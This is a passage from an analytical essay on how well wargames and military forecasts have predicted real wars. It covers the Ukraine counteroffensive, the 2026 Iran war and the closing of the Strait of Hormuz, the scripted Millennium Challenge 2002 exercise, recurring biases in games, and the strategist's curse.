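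Both sides are partly right, as *Russia's Shock and Awe* (2022) shows. Edmonds and Michael Kofman published it in Foreign Affairs three days before the invasion. They correctly forecast that Russia would attack far beyond the east and try to seize the capital to install a friendly government, and they did not predict how long it would take to succeed. But they also thought that Ukraine's weaker army could not practically defend such a vast country, which was badly wrong. Cohen and O'Brien's collection would be more useful if independent readers separately scored each article's forecasts of Russia's aims, the speed of its advance and the final result.

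### Forecasting the long phase

Planners had much better information about both armies by 2023, when Ukraine prepared a counteroffensive. The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (2023) reports that Ukrainian, American and British officers held eight major tabletop games to build the plan. Western officials said the games supported one massed attack south to the Sea of Azov, which would cut Russia's land route to Crimea.

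According to The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, Ukrainian troops were supposed to advance nearly nine miles to the village of Robotyne on the first day of the counteroffensive. They met much denser minefields than they expected and did not take the village until late August, almost 12 weeks later. After 100 days they had advanced about 20 km (12 miles), and they never came close to the sea.

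Ukraine did not carry out the plan that the games supported. It divided its forces among three attacks, so nobody knows how a single attack would have gone. A senior Ukrainian military official therefore went too far in concluding that wargaming "doesn't work," a view based partly on how quickly drones were changing the battlefield. But the planners' goal for the first day of the main attack was a definite forecast, and they missed it by a factor of about 80.

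The error arose partly because the Russian army had changed. Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, finds that it had become more flexible and effective in defense, though it still wasted troops on aggressive counterattacks. Someone who lowered their prewar opinion of the army after its retreat from Kyiv would have underestimated it a year later. Dupuy's combat effectiveness values also go out of date when an army changes.

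In matrix games, players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. Zwarts reports that players in matrix games from the first three months of the war predicted Russian decisions correctly 23%, 55% or 75% of the time. According to Zwarts, the best predictors were not the senior experts, which fits Green and Armstrong's finding that experience did not make experts better at forecasting conflicts. Zwarts's slides don't give the number of decisions or how accurate guessing would have been, so even 75% is hard to interpret.

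The movement of the front may be easier to predict than the war's opening was. Kofman writes in *The Russia-Ukraine War Military Operations and Battlefield Dynamics* that after the first month the war began to follow the historical pattern of large conventional wars. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* tracks the war through casualty rates, territory gained and meters advanced per day, which are definite enough to score forecasts against. Any such forecast should have to beat the assumption that the front will hardly move. From the end of 2022 through 2025, neither side gained more than about 1% of Ukraine's territory in a year, so that assumption would have been more accurate than the predictions of the 2023 counteroffensive's planners. It would have failed badly in September 2022, though, and it doesn't predict who will win. The war was still going on in September 2026, so forecasts of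 its outcome can't be scored yet.

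## Games about Iran compared with the 2026 war

American officials and researchers ran wargames about conflicts with Iran for about two decades before the United States went to war with it in 2026. Their best-known conclusion was that Iran would respond to a major attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf that carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran did close it. But most of these games are secret, so much of the evidence about them comes from people who described them only after the war began.

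### The war so far

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and on March 4 it announced that the Strait of Hormuz was closed. The price of Brent crude oil rose as high as $126 a barrel. A ceasefire began on April 8, and five days later the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. The two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war on June 17. But according to Brown and Harvey (2026, *Iran strikes three vessels near Strait of Hormuz*), Iran fired on three commercial ships on July 7, and the fighting resumed the next day.

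The extent of the strait's closure has varied. In June, James Jackson put ordinary commercial traffic at less than a tenth of its prewar level in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026). By August much more oil was getting out, mostly along a corridor the US military had set up near the coast of Oman. *The Iran war could last 'deep into 2027'* (Ma, 2026) reports estimates of 6 to 10 million barrels a day, compared with 20 million before the war. Preliminary estimates for October were about 14 million.

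Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reports that Iran ordered a tighter closure in late November. Reuters' *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine* (2026) reports that on December 2 Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait to normal shipping until the United States ended the war and the blockade. A forecast of closure therefore needs to specify a threshold and a duration. If closure means that less than half the usual oil passes through the strait for at least a month, the forecast clearly came true in the spring, but October's traffic would not count as a closure.

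### What people wrote before the war and remembered afterward

In 2011, the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the US Navy, compared a closure of Hormuz with the Allies' failed attack on the Dardanelles in 1915. It warned that Iran might end a conflict "militarily weaker, but politically and strategically stronger," as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Hormuz and Gallipoli* (2026). That describes the summer of 2026 well. But the center called this outcome only "entirely possible," which isn't a probability, and based its study on history instead of a game.

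The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization in Washington, ran a game in 2007 that began after Iran had tested a nuclear weapon, American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Shia militias had attacked Iran's neighbors, and a mine had sunk a tanker in the closed Strait of Hormuz. The players did not predict the closure, because it was part of the starting scenario, as the invasion of Belgium was in the British game of 1905. Washington Examiner's *He war gamed an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) nevertheless credits the Heritage game with "uncanny foresight."

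The game's real forecast was economic. Its model predicted that the oil price would rise from $65 to $150 a barrel, about 130%, if no oil left the strait and governments did not respond. In mid-March 2026 the American oil price was up by about 50%. This is not a clean test of the forecast, because some oil was still getting out and governments had agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, about 20 days of normal traffic through the strait. The model also predicted that a package of measures, including such a release and military protection for shipping, would bring the price nearly back to its starting level, but governments took only some of these measures.

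The other accounts are from memory. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), Dennis Ross, who worked on Iran in the Obama White House, says officials focused first on the strait "every single time." Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who ran or played in several simulated conflicts with Iran, says nothing Iran did was a surprise. Goldenberg, who helped run such games for 15 years, calls Iran's response "entirely predictable" in *I Wargamed Iran for Obama. This Is the Worst-Case Scenario* (2026).

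The games probably reached this conclusion, since several people remember it. But Pollack's claim resembles Nimitz's remark about the Pacific War, and other specialists remember the expert consensus differently. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) lists several important assumptions that the war proved wrong. Nobody has published a count of what the Iranian players did in all the games.

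Forecasting a closure of the Strait of Hormuz also did not require a game. Iran had threatened one repeatedly over the previous two decades, and on February 17, 2026, it briefly closed part of the strait during an exercise named "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz." But someone who believed every threat would have raised many false alarms, so the games could still have been useful if they showed *when* Iran would carry out the threat.

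### The condition the forecast needed

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and Iran did not close the Strait of Hormuz. The forecast that Iran would close it after a major American attack was wrong in 2025 and right in 2026. A forecaster who had put the chance at 90% both times would have an average Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% both times.

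Goldenberg's account of the games suggests a better forecast. Most games began with a limited event, such as an Israeli strike or an attack by an Iranian-allied militia, and the Iranian side usually held back to avoid a full war with the United States. It stopped holding back once the United States had joined the fighting and Iran's government believed its survival was at stake.

This fits both cases. The 2025 strikes hit nuclear sites, while in 2026 the United States helped kill Iran's leader and called for the government to fall. It also fits late 2011, when President Obama secretly warned Khamenei that interfering with the strait would bring a severe military response, and Iran backed down. Ross concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival for the strait. By March 2026 its leaders were already fighting for survival, so the same threat could no longer deter them.

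The forecast should therefore have been that Iran would close the strait within days if an American attack threatened the survival of Iran's government. A forecaster who used this condition to put the chance of closure at 20% in 2025 and 90% in 2026 would have an average Brier score of 0.025.

That excellent score is easy to get now that both results are known, and Goldenberg's article appeared almost three weeks into the war. Two cases also can't show that the threat to the government was the deciding factor. The 2026 attack was larger and longer, and it was the second in nine months. It came after Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was Iran's strongest ally, so Iran had fewer other ways to hit back. If the Pentagon has a game report from before June 2025 that states the condition, the game deserves credit, and releasing the report would settle the question.

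### How the closure differed from what planners expected

Planners and specialists also had expectations about how Iran would fight. The table compares the main ones with what happened.

| Expectation | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Iran closes the strait mainly with mines | Iran relied mainly on missiles and drones, with fewer mines than expected | Mostly wrong |
| Iran closes it only as a last resort | Iran announced the closure on the fifth day | Wrong, unless the attack on the government had already left Iran with no other choice |
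| A closure also stops Iran's own oil exports | Iranian oil kept moving for weeks, until the American blockade in April | Wrong |
| Allied militias join in strongly | Hezbollah and the Iraqi militias did less than expected, and the Houthis of Yemen waited a month | Mostly wrong |
| Iran attacks only those Gulf states that help the United States | Iran attacked all six on the first day | Wrong |
| Iran's government survives the killing of its leaders | Khamenei's son took over, and the government kept control | Right so far |

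The first three errors are connected. A minefield endangers every ship, including Iranian tankers, so planners who expected mines also expected a closure to cut off Iran's main income, and concluded that Iran would close the strait only as a last resort. Missiles and drones let Iran choose its targets. It allowed friendly ships through, charged some of them tolls, and attacked other ships. Ewers and Tabatabai write that they warned in 2020 that Iran was preparing to depend less on the strait so it could withstand a closure, but this was not the prevailing view.

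The score for mines could still change. By late August American officials had reported finding more than 100 suspected mines. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that five tankers struck mines on December 1, and Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026) reports their claim that three more had done so by December 4. The Guards' claims need checking, because Iran uses the danger of mines to push ships onto routes it controls. In November the Guards made a similar claim about three tankers, and the Joint Maritime Information Centre, which the US Navy oversees, called it unconfirmed, according to Euronews.

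Announcing that a channel is mined can also have much of the same effect as mining it. Viscovich (2026), in *The Iran War Highlights New Realities and Changing Paradigms*, argues that when Iran announced in March that it had mined the shipping channels, the threat mattered more than the number of mines. Viscovich also reports that the Houthis later kept two American carrier groups from using the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. If so, the militias helped Iran more than they seemed to in the first month, though still not in the way planners had expected.

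Some forecasts about reopening the strait were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In June 2025 Admiral Brad Cooper, soon to take over US Central Command, told senators that the military could deal with a mined strait in "weeks and months." Nine months after the closure, Iran was still disrupting traffic. Pollack, however, said in June 2026 that the United States would have to land at least a division of troops to hunt down Iran's weapons along the coast, and CIMSEC's Jackson wrote that hitting launchers would never reopen the strait. By August, two weeks of bombing had damaged Iran's coastal radars enough for many tankers to slip out at night, without a landing. The strait remained dangerous, so Pollack and Jackson were right that force had not restored normal trade, but they underestimated how much oil could get through.

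### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous American game about a war in the Gulf took place in the summer of 2002. Congress had ordered the military to test new ways of fighting, and U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the test, spending two years and $250 million on it. In its final report, the command counted more than 13,500 participants, some in the field and others working with computer simulations. It linked 42 simulation programs to track the simulated war.

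The scenario was set in 2007. A renegade commander in a country called Red, which resembled Iran, had seized several islands in the Gulf and was charging ships a toll for escorting them. Blue, the United States, had to secure the shipping lanes, take back the islands and eliminate Red's most dangerous weapons. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the renegade commander.

Blue sent an ultimatum that ended in a demand for unconditional surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. To keep Blue from listening in, he sent orders by motorcycle and launched aircraft with signal lights. Small boats located Blue's fleet. Red then fired cruise missiles from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships, while speedboats full of explosives rammed Blue's ships. Van Riper was widely reported to have sunk 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier. The fight lasted about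 ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024), whose fellow Nate Jones obtained the general's secret report on the exercise.

That report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), shows how the losses disappeared. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience worked out from the simulated missile hits which ships would have been sunk or put out of action. It later emerged that a flaw in the linked simulations had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer then removed all of those hits, which saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But the exercise's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed just four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They had based their number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise." (JTF stands for joint task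 force, Blue's headquarters.)

The controllers restricted Red both before and after the attack:

- Red could not lay mines or fire on American ships from merchant vessels before play began, so Blue's fleet entered the Gulf unopposed.
- For 12 hours each night, Red could not start any significant attack. Under a later version of this rule, Blue could.
- Blue had weapons that did not exist yet. It fired 117 missile interceptors of one kind, although the Navy did not expect its first 50 until 2008, a year after the scenario.
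- From July 29, the sixth day, the exercise director sent orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper.

Red also had to switch on air-defense radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and was not allowed to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper quit partway through. Blue won, and the command acknowledged in its final report that the controllers had scripted the ending to ensure this.

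The organizers defended themselves that September at a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, said the event was an experiment to test ideas such as a permanent headquarters staff and new planning tools. The enemy was free to think but "not unconstrained." Real troops also took part, and their ships and aircraft were available only briefly because of the war in Afghanistan. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it was better to bring the fleet back and get 13 more days of work from it than to let everyone sit idle. He said "the money was well spent," according to Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002).

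Pace was right about the fleet, because restoring the ships let people practice the next operation, as when the Japanese navy brought the *Kaga* back before Midway. Kernan also acknowledged that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward. The scripting is much harder to defend, because an idea isn't tested if the enemy has to cooperate. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko 2015) calls the exercise "corrupted," which describes the second part better than the first, in which Red made its own decisions.

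### Whether Millennium Challenge predicted the 2026 war

Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, an opinion article published about two months into the war, makes the popular argument that Van Riper's report accurately predicted what a country in Iran's position would do. It argues that in both the 2002 game and the 2026 war, the United States issued an ultimatum, closed off talks and then faced an enemy that used cheap weapons and scattered units.

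The most famous event of the exercise, Van Riper's opening strike on a fleet close to his shore, did not happen in 2026. The United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's regular navy before it could leave port. Jackson reported in June that American warships had a near-perfect record of intercepting Iranian missiles, drones and small boats. The exercise therefore looks much too pessimistic about American ships, although the ships in 2026 had 24 more years of technology and recent experience against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

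But the real ships mostly avoided the situation that doomed Blue's fleet. Blue's ships were near the coast because a landing was planned and the exercise had to keep out of busy shipping lanes. In 2026, Viscovich writes, the carriers stayed far out at sea, beyond the range of Iran's drones and anti-ship missiles. Viscovich also thought the Navy was unlikely to escort tankers through the strait on a large scale, because it could lose destroyers that cost $2.5 billion each. The warning from 2002 was that a fleet waiting close to a hostile shore could suffer terrible losses in a surprise attack. The Navy has not tested this, and it may have kept its distance partly because officers had learned the lesson.

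The exercise was more useful as a warning about strategy. Iran used cheap weapons to deny a far stronger navy control of the strait, much as Van Riper had tried to do. It had also authorized its provincial commands to fire without orders from the capital, which helped it keep fighting after it lost its leader. Van Riper similarly preferred commanders who could act alone.

Even here, the mechanism was different, because Van Riper sank warships while Iran frightened the owners and insurers of merchant ships. Jackson explains that insurers set their prices by the chance that one missile gets through, so stopping 99 out of 100 does not bring the traffic back. The same thing had already happened in the Red Sea. From 2024, container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75% and stayed low, although American and allied ships intercepted most Houthi missiles. The Red Sea was a better guide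 to Hormuz than the 2002 exercise, whose simulations did not represent the infrastructure of neutral countries.

Two other similarities count for little as predictions. The game had a commander charging tolls in the Gulf, much like Iran in 2026, but the organizers wrote the tolls into the scenario. Just Security also points out that Red's government was still in power at the end, as Iran's is now. But Blue was not trying to overthrow Red's government, so its survival did not predict what would happen in a war in which the United States called for Iran's government to fall.

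### Whether the government ignored accurate warnings

Ewers and Tabatabai argue that American planning did not fail, because planners had spent decades studying much of what happened. For them, the question is whether the president took the planners' findings seriously. Small Wars Journal goes further, saying that decision-makers disregarded military simulations and expert warnings. The White House disagrees. Spokesperson Olivia Wales told The New York Times that "the entire administration was prepared for any action taken by the Iranian regime." She said that President Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping, and that American forces destroyed many mines and more than 40 vessels that could lay them.

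Trump probably knew that Iran might close the strait, as the White House says. John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, says the strait was central to their discussions of Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly raised the danger again before the attack, and Trump replied that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait and that the military could reopen it if Iran did close it. He therefore seems to have heard the warning but disbelieved part of it, as Japan's ministers did with the Total War Research Institute's forecast in 1941.

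Some of the reasons for disbelief came from the experts themselves. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, which follows from the planners' assumption that mines would stop Iran's own tankers. Iran's restraint that month seemed to confirm this. Trump was also partly right when he said in March that nobody had expected Iran to attack the Gulf states. Goldenberg replies that experts commonly expected attacks on bases and oil facilities across the region, but Ewers and Tabatabai say no one foresaw how fast and intense they would be.

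The evidence on preparation is mixed. The attacks on Iran's minelaying vessels may be one reason Iran used fewer mines than planners expected. If so, the warning about mines was useful, but acting on it made the prediction look less accurate. The 2011 study had called clearing mines one of the Navy's weakest skills and urged the Navy to secure allied help. But the Navy retired its minesweepers in Bahrain less than a year before the war, and the administration did little to line up allies who could help clear the strait.

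Predicting how long the strait would stay closed probably mattered more than predicting that it would close. If one adviser gives a 90% chance of closure but expects the Navy to reopen the strait within a month, that forecast implies an average of 0.9 months of closure. If another gives only a 50% chance but expects a closure to last nine months, the average is 4.5 months, five times as long. An official could therefore accept all the games' findings about Iran's first move and still badly underestimate the damage from the war.

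Even a perfect forecast would not have settled whether to attack. Supporters of the war argued that leaving Iran alone was more dangerous in the long run, and a president could accept a high risk of closure for that reason. To tell whether Trump accepted or dismissed that risk, investigators would need the written advice from before February 28, including how likely the advisers thought a closure was and how long they expected it to last.

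## Biases that recur across games and models

Officials who receive a warning from a wargame, as American officials did about Iran, can better judge how far to trust it if they know which mistakes games and models tend to make and how those mistakes skew the results. Curry's review of declassified games, cited earlier on tank duels and Soviet trucks, is a broad public survey of such mistakes.

### Curry's review of past games

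Curry, who spent ten years collecting and republishing old military games, chose examples from 1896 to 2014. Some of the games' rules ignored experience. In 1896, British Army umpires could let cavalry charge artillery head-on, four decades after the Light Brigade's disastrous charge in the Crimean War. Other rules left out rare events that can decide a battle. In a naval game that many officers played between 1898 and 1918, no single hit could destroy a powerful ship. At Jutland in 1916, Britain lost three large warships after German hits set fire to badly stored explosives.

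The US Naval War College's 1936 rules were written for a decisive daytime battle between big-gun ships. They gave aircraft a minor role and left out convoys. In the Pacific war, aircraft dominated and most gun battles took place at night. The Cold War games that differed on tank duels also differed on anti-tank missiles.

Curry concludes that "more often than not" professional games are flawed in much of what they assess about future wars. The examples prove that respected games contained serious errors, but they can't show how common such errors are, because Curry chose them by hand, set no minimum size for an error, and did not count what each game got right. The two Ukraine examples are hobby games. Even if Curry had picked 15 professional games at random and found ten badly flawed, the true share of badly flawed professional games could have been anywhere from about 40% to nearly 90%.

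Curry also concedes that judging a game by its rules alone would be unfair, because designers have to write rules for unlikely battles too. The review ends with a call for studies of large samples of old games, which would be the right way to test its conclusion.

### Sponsors and umpires who protect a plan

A sponsor who has already chosen a plan usually wants the game to support it, and the umpires often work for the sponsor. They can favor the plan by shaping the scenario, ruling generously or leaving something out of the report. This usually makes the plan look better than it is, as the rulings in the Midway and Millennium Challenge games did. But a sponsor who wants money for more ships may prefer a game that Blue loses for lack of them.

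Downes-Martin and colleagues divided 17 experienced gamers into two teams. One team listed what makes an honest game useful, and the other worked out how to make a deceptive game look sound to the people who rely on it. They noted that nearly all cases of scientific fraud share three conditions: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody in their field expected to get exactly the same result twice. Wargaming meets all three. This shows that cheating would be easy to do and hard to catch, but not how often it happens.

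The group recommends that Blue should always be able to lose, and that an independent board should review the assumptions, rulings and report. It also recommends that sponsors play Red and never Blue or the umpire. A sponsor on the Red team has a reason to look for weaknesses in the plan, although one determined to see the plan succeed could play Red badly. The group also wants designers to stay as close as possible to the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the result, but not to let those preconceptions drive the game. It is hard to see how a designer could do both. These rules are sensible and come from people who know the work, but the group had no comparison of games with and without them.

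Some organizations do accept a defeat in a wargame. General John Hyten, then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2021 that a new American way of fighting had "failed miserably" in a game. The Joint Chiefs then began revising that approach.

### Red players who think like Blue

Officers from the sponsor's own forces often play the enemy. They know their own doctrine best, so they tend to give the enemy the same habits. The Chinese navy had this problem in games where the enemy was the United States. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) quotes a Chinese admiral's complaint that the two sides "were like twins," with the same equipment, organization and thinking. The navy set up a special center to play the Americans more realistically.

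This bias can make the enemy look either too strong or too weak. An American officer playing Russia may coordinate tanks, artillery and supply trucks better than Russian officers would, which makes Russia look too strong. The same officer may never think of kamikaze attacks, or of charging ships a toll to pass through a strait, which makes the enemy look less dangerous than it is.

The usual remedy is an expert Red team that studies the enemy full time. Sullivan, a civilian intelligence official with the US Army, played in 12 games in five years and commanded Red in nine. Red's players get much more practice than Blue's, who may be trying out their war plan for the first time. Blue's players sometimes respond to an unwelcome move by saying it would never happen or that Red cheated.

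A Red team that beats Blue may be stronger than the real enemy. Observers from the Defense Secretary's office once asked Sullivan how much better the Red team was than the real enemy would be. Sullivan answered that it was probably better, because its members understood Blue as well as they understood Red and could have taken over immediately as Blue's commanders. Playing against such a team is excellent practice for Blue, but a forecast based on the game would probably overstate the enemy's strength.

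A better test would compare a Red team's moves with what the enemy later did. Zwarts's figures from games early in the Ukraine war are a rough first attempt at this, and they suggest that seniority is a poor way to choose Red players.

### Equal skill and equal will

Modelers can count tanks, but they have no agreed way to measure skill or the will to fight. The simplest choice is to leave both out, which amounts to assuming that the two sides are equal in them and so overrates the worse army. This assumption helped make the 1991 casualty estimates too high, and RAND's review of its Russia games found that Russian troops were less well trained than the games had assumed.

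The effect can be large. If 1,000 Blue fighters meet 1,000 equally good Red fighters under Lanchester's square law, the two sides destroy each other. But if a fifth of the Red fighters surrender before the first shot, Blue wins with 600 fighters left.

Leaving out the human side can also mislead analysts about weapons. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) cites research on American air combat in Korea and Vietnam, which found that 80% to 90% of pilots shot down did not see their attacker until it was too late to react. An analyst who compared only the speed, radar and missiles of the two aircraft would miss the main reason pilots were shot down.

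Players and planners can just as easily overlook whether leaders will be willing to do what a plan requires. In one of Sullivan's games, Blue's officers wanted to strike a nuclear-armed enemy at once and were surprised when the official playing the president took time to think about it. In a 1982 exercise that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack, President Reagan played himself and refused to board the aircraft meant to take him to safety, which upset the plans for keeping the government running.

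Analysts can remedy this by running the model with a range of values for skill and will, including a case in which one army collapses, and saying how likely each case is. Little evidence exists on how well this works, since the Dupuy Institute's test of its skill multiplier was circular. At a minimum, the range shows readers that the result depends on factors nobody has measured.

### Short games and missing supplies

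Senior officers can rarely spare more than a few days for a game, and each turn often represents a day or less of war. Play therefore tends to stop before either side runs out of missiles, trains new troops or moves its factories to war production. Suppose Northland has 1,000 long-range missiles and fires 100 a day. A one-week game ends with 300 missiles left, but in a real war Northland would run out on the tenth day.

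This bias makes wars look shorter and cheaper than they are, and it favors the side that is stronger at the start over the side with more industry or patience. In *The Art of War(games)*, Breeze (2025) reviewed public games about a war between the United States and China and found that they generally understated how fast the two sides would use up weapons and how hard resupply would be. None of the public games Breeze found lasted longer than 30 days, though secret games may well run longer.

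Leaders also expect short wars for reasons other than games. The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* examines Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and the United States in 2003. It blames optimism and a selective reading of history. German planners in 1914, for example, had the quick victories of 1870 in mind. Japan's leaders dismissed the Total War Research Institute's forecast, so a longer game would not have helped them.

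Longer turns are an easy remedy, and in the Marine Corps University's second Ukraine game they helped correct the designers' expectation of a Russian victory. An organization can also play a separate game about supply, as the US Army's command in the Pacific did in 2023. According to Sullivan, the command used the results in real exercises with Australia, which shows that it took the game seriously but not that the supply estimates were right.

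### Precise results from uncertain inputs

A computer model may produce an estimate of 3,127 Blue casualties even though half of its inputs were guesses. Such precision makes readers too confident in the estimate, but doesn't bias it upward or downward.

Hanley explains that large models depend on judgment even when they look mechanical, because modelers cannot compute every possible combination of events and must choose shortcuts. If a battle is described by which units are attacking which and whether each attack succeeds, three units on each side produce 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. For twelve units a side, Hanley calculates that a perfect computer the size of the universe, running for longer than the universe has existed, could not work through them all.

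The data used in combat models can be weak too. Hanley cites a 1973 audit that found that, in 85% of cases, the Pentagon's modelers had used data from sources other than field exercises or real combat. The audit is old, but Hanley writes that sustained efforts to collect data from exercises and combat are now rare.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar warn in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025) that adding computer models to wargames can make this worse. When a human umpire rules that missiles have sunk a carrier, the players can ask why and argue. They are more likely to accept the same ruling from a computer, whose assumptions may be buried in its code. The three work in the Naval War College's wargaming department, which critics had called old-fashioned, so they have a stake in the argument. They still see a use for models, and suggest simulating likely clashes before the game to give the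 umpires a range of results to draw on.

People who forecast without a computer are also too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 countries allied or partnered with NATO. The officials were heavily overconfident and particularly prone to believing that false statements were true. When they called something "almost certain," they were wrong 32% of the time, according to ScienceBlog.

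Two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgments, making it the best-tested remedy for any of these biases. However, this result concerns single judgments, and better calibration doesn't correct bad data in a model.

The model's builders have to compare it with real fighting to repair it. Britain's navy did this from 1942 to 1945 in games that Captain Gilbert Roberts ran for officers who escorted Atlantic convoys. Roberts's team re-enacted recent submarine attacks on the floor, worked out where the submarines must have been, and looked for the best response. The team taught that response to the escorts' captains and then studied how it had worked at sea. Curry counts these games among the most successful ever played. The team could learn from many similar battles over a long campaign, which a planner preparing for a first war cannot do.

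### Remembering the successes

People retell the games that seem to have predicted something and forget the rest, which makes gaming as a whole look more accurate than it is. If each of the 750 games in the Joint Staff's repository had a 2% chance of closely resembling a later event by luck, about 15 would appear to have predicted one.

Nimitz's remark that almost nothing in the Pacific War came as a surprise is the standard example. Compton and colleagues quote it as proof of the value of the Naval War College's games, though they also write that wargames are "not predictive models." Breeze quotes it twice. Neither mentions the daytime fleet battle that the 1936 rules anticipated. Breeze also repeats the mistaken story that a Russian game predicted the defeat at Tannenberg.

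Collecting failures, as Curry does, is a useful correction, but it can't produce a success rate either. Calculating one would require listing every game an organization played in a given period, drawing a random sample, and having people who did not run the games score them. For models, Hanley similarly recommends comparing studies made before an operation with what happened and working out the reasons for any difference. The Pentagon could start with its own repository, but it would have to include games that produced embarrassing reports.

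### The strategist's curse

A forecast can be too optimistic even if nobody favors a plan and every estimate is unbiased. In *The Strategist's Curse* (2015), the political scientist Dan Altman argued that leaders who choose among several plans tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated.

Suppose Northland's planners have four plans for invading Southland, and each has a 50% chance of success. The planners don't know this, and each of their estimates is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, so they rate each plan at either 70% or 30%. These estimates are right on average, but the planners choose the plan with the highest one. At least one of the four plans will be rated at 70% in 15 cases out of 16, so the chosen plan's estimate will average 67.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. With two plans it would average 60%, and with only one it would average the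 correct 50%.

If Northland's president will attack only when the estimated chance of success is at least 60%, the president would not attack given the correct estimate. But the president would attack half the time when considering one plan and 94% of the time when considering four, so more planning makes an unwise war more likely.

The curse also favors plans that are hard to assess. Suppose a cautious plan has a 55% chance of success, and the planners estimate this correctly. A daring plan has a 40% chance, but they are equally likely to rate it at 70% or 10%. Half the time they will choose the daring plan, although it is worse.

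Economists see the same effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites evidence that groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit, which fits the idea that more options make the problem worse. There is no comparable measurement for war plans, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

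The inflated estimate matters because a government deciding whether to fight at all needs to know how good its best plan is. It would not matter if the planners only had to rank their plans. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about business experiments, explains that someone who only wants the best option has to identify it but doesn't need to know exactly how good it is.

One remedy is to have a second team estimate the chosen plan's chance of success without seeing the first team's estimate. In Northland's case, the second team's estimates would average 50% if its errors were unrelated to the first team's. Another remedy is to move each estimate toward the success rate of similar past operations. The estimates with the least evidence behind them should move the most, which would rightly penalize the daring plan.

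Neither remedy works if everyone relies on the same faulty model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average and the analysts check their choice against separate data, yet none of the predicted gain is real. The model is wrong where data are scarce, and the option that looks best is one with little data behind it. Predictions about a bold invasion are likely to have the same problem, because few armies have tried anything like it.

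Repeating a game has the same limit. If Blue's real chance of winning is 40% but the rules wrongly make it 60%, a single game reveals almost nothing. Over a hundred games, Blue will win about 60, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the sponsor will be more confident in the wrong answer. Repetition averages out luck, but to expose a mistake in the rules, the organizers also have to change the rules, the umpires and the Red players between runs.

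### Whether the errors run one way

Some writers think that when war forecasts are wrong, they are nearly always too hopeful. If so, a reader could simply correct for the bias. Toft (2026) calls the Trump administration's misjudgment of Iran the latest case in a long tradition. A War on the Rocks article covering wars from 1914 to Afghanistan finds that overrating one's own side is more common and more damaging than overrating the enemy. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's conclusion that at least some false optimism came before every major war since 1740.

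Looking only at wars makes optimism seem more common than it is. A government that overrates its enemy will often back down or make a deal, and then there is no battle to study. To measure the bias fairly, researchers would also need forecasts from disputes that ended peacefully.

Even among forecasts of operations that armies did carry out, the errors run both ways.

| Who made the forecast | Purpose | Error |
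|---|---|---|
| Russian General Staff, 1914 | Win support for its own plan | Too hopeful about East Prussia |
| Japanese navy before Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Find faults in its own plan | Too pessimistic about its losses |
| Japanese navy before Midway, 1942 | Rehearse a plan already chosen | Too hopeful |
| US Army planners, 1991 | Prepare for casualties | Far too pessimistic |
| Russian leaders, 2022 | Plan an invasion | Too hopeful |
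| Western specialists, 2022 | Assess a possible enemy | Overrated Russia |
| Ukrainian, American and British officers, 2023 | Plan an offensive | Too hopeful |

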